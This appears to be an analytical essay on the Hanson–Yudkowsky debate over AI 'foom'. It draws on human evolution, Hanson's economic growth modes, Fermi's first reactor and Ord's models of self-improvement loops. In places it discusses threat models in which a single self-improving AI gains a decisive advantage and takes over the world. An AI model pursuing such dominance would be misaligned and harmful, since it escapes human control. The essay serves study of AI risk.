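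The spear shows why the threshold mattered. Each stage in its development was hard, and one person is extremely unlikely to have invented them all. Once people could copy well enough, each generation could start from the best existing spear, and people who learned faster could also take in more skills in total. Copying may not be the whole explanation, since *Beyond social learning* (2021) cites growing evidence that many other mechanisms contribute to cultural evolution.

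If Hanson is right, the basic change took place in the group. A population that accumulates ideas is a new kind of optimiser, even if each brain in it differs only slightly from an ape's. This is a problem for Yudkowsky, because much of the gain would then have come from connecting minds rather than redesigning one. But it also fits badly with Hanson's general view that progress consists of many small steps. Several small steps led to one of the largest jumps on record, and someone who measured each step separately would probably have missed the jump. Hanson told AI Impacts that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence his view of intelligence.

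It is therefore hard to say how much ability the human brain itself added. Humans have nuclear weapons and chimpanzees do not, but there are also far more humans, and they can talk and write. As Yudkowsky pointed out, any credit we give to population size or writing cannot also go to better brains. But he also argued that chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. Culture and individual intelligence seem to need each other, so no simple division of the credit will be right.

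### Evolution was not trying to build engineers

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objects that we can learn little from the jump about a process that aims at technological ability from the beginning. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length his argument that chimpanzee evolution did not mainly select for using technology, doing science or accumulating culture. These abilities only partly overlap with what a chimpanzee needs, so it would not be surprising if some simple changes could make chimpanzees much better at them.

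Once evolution started to favour such abilities, Christiano argues, progress was continuous. Humans are clearly better than chimpanzees even at the things chimpanzees evolved to do, but the gap there is much smaller. Unlike evolution, a company that wants an AI to do research will reward research ability in every version it trains. He expects the company to find the simple improvements early. Its equivalent of a chimpanzee would already be worth a decent fraction of a human-level system, and the world would see a series of increasingly useful machines rather than a jump from a useless one to a dominant one.

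Selection could not have favoured a slightly more inventive ape for the sake of descendants who would build cities, just as it could not have favoured sex for its distant benefits. This is true even though evolution always selects for fitness and technology has greatly increased human fitness.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* challenges Christiano further by splitting the argument into two questions. One is *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* The other is whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. If developers overlook some of these changes for years, finding one could produce a jump after all. A commenter who defended Christiano thought the answer to the question about chimps was obviously yes, since humans evolved somehow, and said the important question was whether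 we should expect human developers to miss the equivalent changes.

That seems right, and it narrows the objection. Developers are good at improving what they can measure. But the ability to accumulate culture is useful only among many individuals over a long time, so a test that gives one AI one task would not detect a similar ability. Christiano's argument is strongest for abilities that developers already test and sell, and weaker for abilities that would appear only when a system works on its own successor.

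### Culture as a bottleneck that AI may not have

Another objection accepts that humans made a sudden leap but attributes it to a peculiarity of animal life. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) answers people who expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly start growing far faster than training could improve them. They argue that evolution slowly produced human minds, which then improved far faster than evolution could improve them, and that the same might happen with AI training.

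Pope replied that we know why humans sped up. Culture let them keep part of what each generation had learned. Without culture, the animals in each generation together take many billions of steps of learning over their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die, and differences in reproduction only slightly change the mix of genes. As *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* summarises his case, the gain in efficiency from culture fully explains a jump of several orders of magnitude. Individual brains had been improving smoothly all along, but this did not matter much until culture could preserve what they learned.

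AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate. What a network learns stays in the network, and developers can copy it. Training an AI today is more like raising a child in a society that already has culture than like evolving an ape. So on Pope's account there is no reason to expect the same jump in AI.

The sharpest reply, *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, disputes the biology. Animals have many ways to pass on information without genes. Parents teach, young animals imitate, mothers send hormonal signals, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. If any species could gain hugely by opening such a channel, many should have built civilisations. Pope answered that most of these channels are saturated. A beaver that inherits a dam has an advantage over one that doesn't, but the hundredth generation to inherit a dam starts no further ahead than the second. Human culture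 can pass on more information with each generation, so the advantage compounds.

This repairs the argument but doesn't explain what made the human channel expandable. We do not know how far that depended on brains, language or the number of people. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* also rightly points out that refuting Pope's explanation would not make human evolution strong evidence for a sharp left turn.

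Another reader accepted Pope's account of humans but doubted that AI already has everything culture can offer. Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had made the related point that humans share ideas slowly, through speech and writing, whereas AIs might copy themselves and transfer complete skills. He suggested that humans might be only 1 per cent of the way over the communication threshold. He acknowledged that the first 1 per cent might bring most of the benefit, but noted that printing came long after speech and writing and still seems to have brought larger returns than either. He found it hard to believe that a species as young as ours had already passed all the big thresholds.

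Pope rejects less of the foom scenario than his title might suggest. He accepts that AI progress could become very fast if AIs take over AI research or improve their own training data. But he says these possibilities need to be supported by arguments about AI, which the human leap does not provide.

### Why chimpanzees did not catch up

Whatever started the human takeoff, its benefits stayed within one species. In the comments on *Surprised by Brains*, Hanson explained that useful genes hardly ever cross between species, so when early humans came upon important improvements to the brain, chimpanzees could not copy them. The improvements could spread only as humans spread.

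Trade did not close the gap between humans and chimpanzees either. The Skeptic in the dialogue cites comparative advantage, the economic principle that it is worth trading even with a partner who is worse at everything. The Believer answers that the effort of explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would outweigh anything the chimpanzee could ever give back.

Chimpanzees had enough time to catch up with humans, but they could not copy what humans had. Yudkowsky remarked that humanity is in a foom relative to the rest of the biosphere, although it doesn't seem ridiculously fast to us. He preferred to keep the word for things that are very fast relative to the observer. The human case shows that one group can pull far ahead without being fast in that sense, provided that its rivals cannot copy its advantage.

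The barrier to sharing innovations was much lower among humans. Hanson observed that innovations have spread between people by imitation and conversation as well as by conquest. Differences of language and culture slow the process, but enough still spreads to limit the first inventors' gains. No family or tribe kept language to itself and ruled everyone else. He therefore asked what would stop future innovations from spreading in the same way.

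Yudkowsky thought the answer was obvious. An AI would improve by rewriting the machinery of its own thinking, and a person cannot install a better cortical algorithm or faster neurons. Humans could not use such improvements even if AIs traded them with one another. He added that people can now deliberately move genes between species, but that they needed an enormous technological lead first.

Hanson replied that he had been waiting for Yudkowsky to argue this point clearly. A species barrier may well separate humans from AIs, but not AIs from each other. If there are several AIs, a discovery made by one could soon reach the rest, and the discoverer might profit more from trading than from fighting. For one AI to dominate, something would have to keep its improvements from other AIs, and from the companies building them, as effectively as biology kept human improvements from chimpanzees.

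## Farming and industry

Farming and industry brought the two largest accelerations in economic history, even though the first farmers and factory owners had no species barrier to protect their lead. These accelerations are therefore the best evidence we have on how much growth can speed up while the human brain stays the same, and on how far the gains spread when rivals can learn from whoever is ahead.

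### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) used a few exponential curves to describe two million years of economic growth. Each curve, which he calls a growth mode, has a constant doubling time. He fitted the curves to 54 estimates of world product, the total value of everything people produce. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred it from population, using the fact that most people lived close to subsistence. Hanson updated the oldest population figures before fitting the curves.

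| Growth mode | Doubling time | Year it became dominant | Speedup over the previous mode | Growth in world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 150-fold | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140-fold | over 580-fold by 2000 |

The speedup for hunting is based on a looser comparison than the other two. Hanson measured it against the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size roughly every 34 million years.

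He reasoned that some parts of an economy always grow faster than the whole, but almost always slow down once the size of everything else limits them. Very rarely, a faster process changes the economy so much that total growth rises to match it.

The late date for industry comes from the way Hanson let modes overlap. If the old mode produces *x* and the new one *y*, total output is (*x*<sup>a</sup> + *y*<sup>a</sup>)<sup>1/a</sup>. When *a* is large, the total is close to the output of the bigger mode, so the switch is sharp. When *a* is close to zero, the switch is gradual. The best fit for farming was 2.4, which made sense to Hanson because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry it was 0.094. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm tools, so each mode helped the other grow. On this account, the world was still partway through the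 change in 2000, which is why output was doubling about every 15 years instead of every 6.3.

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming it would bring a speedup like the earlier ones. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing by 144, the unrounded speedup from farming to industry, gives a doubling time of 2.3 weeks for the next mode. Dividing by 246, the speedup from hunting to farming, gives 1.3 weeks.

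These figures are less precise than they look. Hanson fitted the same data almost as well with a plain sum of four exponentials, which had an average error of 1.8 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for the original fit. That version splits the industrial acceleration into two smaller steps, and its ratios imply that the next doubling time could be from about three weeks to four years. Econlib (2008) reported his prediction that a 60- to 250-fold speedup would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, and his range requires a starting doubling time of 6.3 years instead.

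Hanson's wording also became more cautious. In the May 2000 revision of the paper, he found it hard to escape the conclusion that a dramatic change was likely within a century. By December, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" one.

Growth since then has been slower than Hanson's preferred model predicted. In 2020, when the farming and industrial modes should contribute equally, the formula gives a growth rate halfway between theirs, or one doubling every 12.5 years. But the latest doubling of world output took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, according to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Hanson had warned that his dates were less reliable than his growth rates. When he refitted the model using only data up to 1900, he got nearly the same doubling time for industry but a transition date of about 2060.

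In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson estimated that the switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries, each much less than the time the economy had previously taken to double. He expects the next switch to take years. In one illustration, a growth mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Even with growth this fast, people would have several years between the first signs and full speed.

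### Who shared in the gains

Hanson's case against a local foom depends less on these rates than on who benefited. He listed factors that decide how far the winner of a competition gets ahead. He noted that farming and industry produced much less inequality between competitors than the origin of life, whose winners seem to have eliminated every other form of life on Earth. He again attributed the difference mainly to leakage, and thought that shared standards had made copying easier.

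Hanson and Yudkowsky agree on this part of the record. Yudkowsky said that something had taken over the world twice before, and added that he was "not thinking of farming or industry, of course". They disagree about whether advanced AI would resemble farming and industry or those two earlier takeovers. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

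*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later restatement in which Hanson still expected a transition of about a decade, followed by an economy that doubles every few months or faster. He explained that growth had been steady because innovations are typically tiny compared with the world economy. A single invention therefore rarely gives its owner much power over everyone else.

The history of farming and industry is more reassuring about a single inventor or firm than about a larger group. No inventor or firm used industry to take over the world, but the industrial countries of Europe did conquer much of it, and farmers had earlier displaced hunters across large areas. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano suggested that an apparent jump in world growth can start locally, when a small group grows faster than everyone else for a long time before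 it is large enough to affect the total.

Hanson's forecast makes this more worrying. When the doubling time is 15 years, a country that starts growing a century before its neighbour gains a hundredfold advantage. At the forecast doubling time of two weeks, a head start of about three months would be enough. For the gains to spread as widely as they did from industrial England, copying would have to speed up by about as much as growth. Leakage has increased over history, as Hanson says, but we can't tell from the record of farming and industry whether it would keep up with a change that fast.

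### Scale, specialists and surplus

Hanson explained both accelerations mainly by scale. Foragers slowly accumulated knowledge of plants and animals until they knew enough to live off what grew in one place. Writing appeared at roughly the same time, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farmers. Scientific thinking had also appeared in many times and places without transforming the economy. Hanson guessed that industry took off when the economy became large and dense enough to support networks of science-like specialists who could share ideas directly.

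Hanson had some evidence for this, though he considered it weak. If a new mode grows at its own fast rate from the start, it should be detectable on a small scale before it dominates. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from roughly 1750, when world output took around a century to double. The mode he predicted doesn't yet show up in the same test. His nearest candidate was computer hardware, which was doubling every one to two years, more than twenty times too slowly.

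Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has reviewed the evidence on premodern growth, cites another explanation for why industry began in England, from the economic historian Robert Allen. Expanding trade raised English wages, which made it worth inventing machines to save labour, and England had cheap coal to run them. In this account too, industry began because of the circumstances people faced, not a change in how their minds worked.

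Yudkowsky admitted that farming had not crossed his mind when he thought of major innovations. Asked to fit it into his scheme, he began with evolution, which gave humans language, an understanding of cause and effect, and long-range planning. People then noticed that sown seeds grow, saw that this would be useful six months later, and told their friends and children. In his view, the discovery had no direct significance for optimisation until the population grew. Once farmers grew more than they needed, tax collectors took the surplus, which paid for governments, cities and specialised professions. People in the cities then invented writing.

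This agrees with Hanson's history more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both men thought that farming led to writing, and both gave specialists an important role. Yudkowsky disagreed about farming's relevance. He thought farming "sets too low a standard" for judging an invention that might take over the world, because it supplied more brains without improving any of them.

### Which graph to draw

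For the same reason, Yudkowsky objected to extending Hanson's curves into a future with self-improving AI. Hanson plots output against time, but Yudkowsky said the graph should instead plot the optimisation going in against the optimised products coming out.

He illustrated the difference with Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Human engineers produce that trend, so its pace depends on how fast they think. If minds running a million times faster took over the work, each improvement might take just as much thought but would take far less calendar time.

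He also found it implausible that Hanson would predict a doubling time of about a month whether the next big innovation was a series of drugs that slightly raised intelligence or an AI that rewrote itself. Hanson replied that his estimate averaged over whatever might come next, and that he did not claim every innovation would have the same effect.

Yudkowsky's graph is the more relevant one if we can measure what goes into it, but he said he was eyeballing a mental picture. We can try a rough version for the farming era. Output per person changed little, so world product roughly tracked population, and the number of people alive is a crude measure of how much thinking was done. If output doubled every 909 years throughout the era, each doubling took twice as many person-years as the one before, because twice as many people were alive. The returns to thought would then have fallen steeply,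 which would count against foom.

But in 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that the growth rate had risen in proportion to population. In that case, each doubling took the same number of person-years and returns did not fall. Yudkowsky would add that counts of people and grain measure knowledge poorly. Even with that measure, whether returns fell depends on the shape of premodern growth.

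### Hammers and hemlock

The argument about graphs grew into a disagreement over how to reason about new things. Hanson held that we always understand them through abstractions, which keep some details and ignore others. To work out how hard a hammer hits, we need its length and the mass of its head, but to decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm, we need to know that it is long and conducts electricity. Neither description is deeper than the other. He relied on abstractions from the study of economic growth because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his own.

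Yudkowsky answered with the example of Socrates drinking hemlock. One can predict his death from the deaths of other people who drank it, or from chemistry, by working out that a substance in the plant will disrupt the connection between his nerves and muscles, even if nobody has ever seen this happen. Yudkowsky thought only the second kind of reasoning could still work when the underlying causes change. In his view, calling human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI by the single name "singularity" nearly settled the argument in advance.

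He was right that the grouping needs a defence, and "things that suddenly sped up growth" is a weak one. But his own method works for hemlock because chemists know a lot about molecules, and nobody knew nearly as much about how a mind would improve itself. He accepted that his method could support only loose conclusions, such as that progress should speed up. Hanson was not very confident in his series either, and put the chance that it would fail to continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

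### If the early figures are wrong

Both sides of the argument about growth rates assume we know roughly how fast the premodern world grew. Garfinkel (2020) concluded in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* that we mostly don't know this. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel was testing Kremer's theory, not Hanson's, but the problem affects both because De Long's series used the same population figures for that period.

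The hunting mode has even less support. Hanson took one study's estimate of about 10,000 people two million years ago and another's of about half a million, which he placed at 750,000 BC. That fiftyfold rise over 1.25 million years means the population doubled about every 220,000 years, almost exactly the doubling time in his table. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he later called the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

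Garfinkel found very little support for Kremer's theory, and thought that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fitted the evidence at least as well. When he ran a regression on population growth up to 1700, he could not rule out plain exponential growth. Christiano argued in reply that if population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would imply 13,000-fold growth, far more than anyone believes. He concluded that growth must have sped up at some point before industry. But he conceded that if the population figure for AD 1 is wrong by half, the implied growth could fall to about a hundredfold, which is much easier to believe.

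David Roodman, who had modelled long-run growth for Open Philanthropy, thought that Garfinkel was testing too narrow a claim, because the growth rate can rise without rising in proportion to the size of the economy. Roodman estimated that since 10,000 BC it had risen roughly as output to the power 0.55. If population again stands in for output, each doubling took about 37 per cent more person-years than the one before, so returns fell, but much less steeply than in Hanson's farming mode. Roodman was open to the idea that growth came in distinct episodes, because his own smooth curve gave only about a one in ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820. He also pointed out that nobody, including Hanson, had properly tested how well a series of modes fits the data.

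Without the early figures, a large acceleration around the Industrial Revolution remains, and Garfinkel considers it beyond serious doubt. But Hanson's forecast loses most of its basis. The speedups that came with hunting and farming both depend on the doubtful data, and even calculating the speedup that came with industry requires a doubling time for the farming era. That leaves one uncertain ratio, which can't establish that transitions tend to be of similar size. A much faster growth mode could still arrive, but we would have little reason to expect a doubling time of two weeks rather than two years.

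The evidence that the gains spread is stronger, because it doesn't depend on estimates of world output in 5000 BC. Garfinkel's review also draws on radiocarbon studies, which use the dates of ancient remains to track how many people lived in a region. They suggest that farming sped up population growth separately in different parts of the world. These dates are open to dispute too, but if they are right, no single group of early farmers could have kept the advantage to itself.

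## The first nuclear reactor and the mathematics of feedback

Nobody knows how many discoveries it takes to produce one more discovery, so we cannot work out from the history of farming and industry how strong the feedback was. Physicists can, however, directly measure the feedback in a nuclear reactor. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* uses the first reactor to explain how a loop that repeats the same step can still produce a sudden change.

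When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other uranium atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further splits each split sets off. Many neutrons escape or hit something that absorbs them. A bigger pile of uranium loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so its builders can raise *k* just by adding more of the same material.

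### Layer 57

In October and November 1942, Enrico Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite in a court under the stadium stands at the University of Chicago. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the If Anyone Builds It online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reports that the pile contained 45,000 graphite blocks and about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide.

The team knew roughly where the threshold lay before reaching it. Each night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive it had become. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, lists 470 counts a minute at layer 36, 1,360 at layer 45, 4,400 at layer 51 and 12,400 at layer 54. He divided the square of the pile's effective radius by these counts and got 149, 70, 25 and 9.5. If the trend continued, the ratio would reach zero at about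 layer 56, where the count would become infinite. The team added one layer beyond that and stopped.

Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept the reaction in check. On 2 December, Fermi had the last control rod pulled out a little at a time. After each step, the line on the chart recorder rose and then levelled off, as he expected. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the line would not level off. The pile ran for 28 minutes. In Yudkowsky's account, its activity doubled every two minutes, so it rose 16,384-fold over 14 doublings.

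Yudkowsky gives *k* for this run as 1.0006 and contrasts it with 0.9994. Adding one brick or moving a control rod another foot can make the difference between these values. He says Fermi would have put students in Chicago in danger if he had assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56.

The last layer was more of the same material, not a basic change in structure, and it mattered because of the layers already in place. If self-improving AI has a similar threshold, a routine improvement could start a foom, while a deep redesign that left *k* at 0.8 would not.

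### What the threshold changes

Suppose each improvement to an AI leads, on average, to *k* further improvements. The first improvement then leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*<sup>2</sup> more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total, counting the first, is 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when *k* is 0.9, and about 1,667 when *k* is 0.9994. If *k* is 1 or above, the total grows without limit.

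Values of *k* just below and just above 1 give similar results at first. After 100 rounds, the running total is 97 for a *k* of 0.9994 and 103 for a *k* of 1.0006. After 10,000 rounds, the totals are about 1,660 and 670,000. Fermi noticed the same thing in the pile. Activity took a long time to level off when *k* was just below 1 and rose slowly when *k* was just above 1, so an observer had to wait to tell which was happening.

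But a feedback loop's output climbs even before it reaches the threshold. Fermi's foil counts rose steeply well before layer 56, because each stray neutron was already setting off a longer and longer chain. A developer who could count improvements might get the same kind of warning, as the total number of improvements from each new idea went from 2 to 10 to 100. This makes an approaching foom somewhat easier to notice than Yudkowsky's talk of a threshold suggests. The warning would fail if a single change raised *k* from 0.5 to 1.2, or if nobody could agree on what to count.

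The size of each improvement also matters. If every improvement makes the system 1 per cent more capable, ten add only about 10 per cent, but 1,667 multiply its capability by about 16 million. A loop that never becomes self-sustaining could therefore, in principle, cover the twenty doublings that Yudkowsky put at the top of his range for reaching nanotechnology. This would take thousands of rounds, so whether it counted as a foom would depend on how long each round took.

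### Why the pile took two minutes to double

The length of a round is called the generation time. Most neutrons emerge at the moment an atom splits, and these "prompt" neutrons last about a thousandth of a second in a typical reactor. When *k* is 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,156 generations, since 1.0006<sup>1,156</sup> is about 2. If all the neutrons in the pile had been prompt, its activity would have doubled roughly every 1.2 seconds, or about a hundred times in two minutes.

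About 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 come later, from fragments of split atoms that take a while to decay. Their average delay is around 15 seconds. The average generation time is therefore

0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 15 ≈ 0.0985 seconds,

and 1,156 generations take about 114 seconds, close to the two minutes in Yudkowsky's story. The growth could not get ahead of these late neutrons. The prompt ones alone had a multiplication factor of 1.0006 × 0.9935, or about 0.994, so without the late arrivals the chain would have died out.

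We can check this with the standard equation in *Reactor Period*, from a US Department of Energy training handbook. The equation gives the time for activity to grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) as the sum of a prompt term and a delayed term. With the same constants, the prompt term is less than 2 seconds and the delayed term is about 147 seconds, which implies a doubling time of 1.7 minutes.

Fermi's own report is less clear. He wrote that with all the cadmium out, when *k* was about 1.0006, activity doubled roughly every minute, but he also gave a "relaxation time" of about two minutes. If he meant the time to grow by a factor of *e*, the doubling time was about 83 seconds. Later writers may have confused the two figures, or the last rod may still have been partly in on the first day. By any of these figures, the late neutrons made the pile's activity grow at least fifty times more slowly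 than it would have without them.

That protection disappears as *k* rises to about 1.0065, where prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. Engineers call this condition prompt critical. The figures below use the same constants and treat all the late neutrons as one group.

| *k* | Multiplication by prompt neutrons alone | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 0.994 | 1.7 minutes |
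| 1.003 | 0.996 | 13 seconds |
| 1.0065 | 1.000 | 1 second |
| 1.01 | 1.003 | 0.2 seconds |

*If Anyone Builds It* stresses how narrow the margin is between a useful reactor and one that explodes. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) points out that the growth rate of the neutron population changes smoothly through the prompt critical point. Both are right, because the doubling time falls smoothly but shrinks about 500-fold while *k* rises by less than 1 per cent.

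For an AI, *k* above 1 likewise means that progress will feed itself, but it doesn't determine how fast. Suppose *k* is 1.1. Doubling then takes a little over seven generations, and twenty doublings take about 145. Those 145 generations would last about 73 years if each took six months, the time it takes to build and train a new model, but only six days if each took an hour.

### Flat or foom?

Yudkowsky went further than claiming that self-improvement has a threshold. He argued that a process folded in on itself will almost certainly either "peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM". This is his bluntest statement of the keyhole argument, quoted in *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* on Issa Rice's wiki.

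A simple equation shows what he had in mind. Let *A* be the capability of the system that does the research, and suppose that

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*<sup>*p*</sup>.

The left side is the speed at which capability grows. The constant *c* sets the pace, and the exponent *p* determines how strongly present capability affects further progress. Say human researchers would have produced exponential growth (*p* = 1). If an AI that thinks *A* times as fast replaces them, *p* rises to 2. Yudkowsky's "folding in" amounts to this kind of increase in *p*.

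When *p* is not 1, the solution is

*A*<sup>1−*p*</sup> = *A*<sub>0</sub><sup>1−*p*</sup> + (1 − *p*)*ct*,

where *A*<sub>0</sub> is the starting capability. When *p* is 1, it is *A* = *A*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*ct*</sup>. The table starts all three examples at a capability of 1 and sets *c* to 1 per year.

| Time in years | *p* = 0.5: *A* = (1 + *t*/2)<sup>2</sup> | *p* = 1: *A* = *e*<sup>*t*</sup> | *p* = 2: *A* = 1/(1 − *t*) |
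|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | no value |
| 10 | 36 | about 22,000 | no value |

When *p* is 2, the curve becomes vertical after exactly one year. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and any *p* above 1 eventually produces one. When *p* is 1, the doubling time stays at about eight months. When *p* is 0.5, capability still passes every level eventually, but progress slows in percentage terms. Going from 1 to 2 takes ten months, and from 100 to 200 takes more than eight years.

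Yudkowsky is right on the narrow point that steady exponential growth needs *p* to be exactly 1, which economists also call a knife-edge. But people could follow many kinds of progress that are not exponential. A wide range of values, every *p* between 0 and 1, gives growth that neither stops nor explodes. A system growing this way could become a thousand times more capable, even though one could call its growth flat because the percentage rate keeps falling.

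Exponents close to 1 are also hard to tell apart over a limited period. With the same starting point and *c*, exponents of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 give capabilities of 2.6, 2.7 and 2.9 after one year. After five years they give 58, 148 and 1,024. The curve for 1.1 becomes vertical after ten years, but nobody would observe this if the system hit a physical limit after five.

With *p* at 2 and *c* at 0.01 per year, the first doubling takes fifty years. Capability reaches 100 after 99 years and 10,000 less than four days before the singularity. This pattern worries Yudkowsky, and someone who measured only the first fifty years would find it reassuring. But it requires the exponent to stay the same throughout.

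Unlike this curve, the activity in Fermi's pile grew exponentially and would never have reached a singularity, because *k* stayed almost constant as the activity rose. Crossing *k* = 1 changed the growth rate from slightly negative to slightly positive. For the curve to become vertical, the feedback would also have to get stronger or faster as the system improved. The reactor is therefore good evidence that a feedback loop can go from dying out to growing, but not that the growth must be explosive.

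The pile's operators could also get it through Yudkowsky's keyhole whenever they wanted. Fermi explained that they held the power steady by pushing the rod in or out a centimetre or two every so often, which kept *k* at almost exactly 1. An exact balance is unlikely by chance but easy when something corrects each departure from it. Whether anything would make such corrections for an AI is a separate question. A developer or regulator could try to hold back the pace, but neither would have instruments like Fermi's.

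A reader of Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* objected that Yudkowsky could not call a gentle takeoff unlikely while also saying that nobody could make numerical predictions about a foom. Yudkowsky replied that predicting an asteroid's exact path is a different problem from estimating the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit Earth. The distinction is fair, but estimating the chance of a gentle takeoff still requires some idea of which exponents are likely. His main reason for dismissing low exponents was the steady progress of human evolution, which is a record of intelligence only up to the human level.

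Economists have a way to break the exponent into parts. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from their standard model of research, in which

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>.

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* is positive because ideas get harder to find. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *A* can stand for their efficiency, and *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting this into the equation gives *p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.

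The curve therefore has a singularity if *λ* is larger than *β*. Suppose *λ* is 0.6, so that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about half. A *β* of 0.4 then gives an exponent of 1.2, and a *β* of 0.8 gives 0.8. The mathematics doesn't favour either case, so researchers have to estimate the values for AI from data. Ord adds that this model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. It leaves out the possibility that an AI could also become more intelligent.

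### Shrinking the generation time

Ord mainly wants to find out when a self-improvement loop can produce a singularity. He concludes, for two reasons, that the usual equation makes this look easier than it is.

The equation allows only powers of *A*, and with powers, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord replaces *A*<sup>*p*</sup> with a general function *f*(*A*). A small gain d*A* then takes time d*A*/*f*(*A*), so the time to rise from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/*f*(*A*). If the integral is finite, there is a singularity. If *f*(*A*) is *A* log *A*, the integral is infinite, so capability grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. With natural logarithms, a start at 2 and time in years, it reaches about 7 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 2.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> after four.

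Ord thinks a loop could behave this way if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew. He admits that only a narrow range of functions has this property, but his other reason makes the range much wider.

The usual equation assumes that every gain feeds back immediately, but someone has to design, train and test each new AI before it can work on the next. Ord therefore treats progress as a series of steps, in which capability goes from *A* to *A* + *f*(*A*). If *f*(*A*) is *A*<sup>2</sup> and capability starts at 1, the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. With one step a year, capability has only doubled after the first year, when the continuous version with *c* at 1 per year would reach infinity. The stepped version never reaches infinity, because a finite number of finite steps adds up to a finite total.

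A singularity is possible only if infinitely many steps fit into a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero, and quickly enough to keep the total finite. If the steps take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If they take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total is one year. Ord calls the requirement of a finite total the Zeno condition, after Zeno's puzzles about infinitely many steps. He proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times meet this condition and capability has no upper limit.

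The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had proposed a loop like this in 1985. In his version, AIs take over making faster computers and double their speed in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. After four years they would have gone through infinitely many doublings. The size of each gain stays the same, and only the time it takes changes.

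The result does not limit fooms, because a loop without a singularity can still grow extremely fast. Ord gives two examples to show how sharp his condition is. In the first, which has no singularity, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* as long as the first, and each generation multiplies capability by 2<sup>*A*</sup>. In the second, which has a singularity, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> as long as the first and adds only 1/*n* to capability. If the first generation takes a month and capability starts at 1, the loop without a singularity passes 10<sup>600</sup> in just over two months, while the other takes more than eight years to reach its singularity.

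A foom requires only a large gain in a short time, so growth need not become infinite. The sequence that starts 1, 2, 6, 42 grows more than three-million-fold in five steps. With a fixed generation time of one week, it would produce a foom in five weeks without a singularity. With a generation time of six months, the same gain would take two and a half years. Ord himself warns that AI research could become dangerously fast even if it only ran ten times faster and the shape of the curve stayed the same.

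He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades, and finding a better way to train a large model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but this affects only a small part of what makes it capable, and the gains would probably run out soon if nothing else changed.

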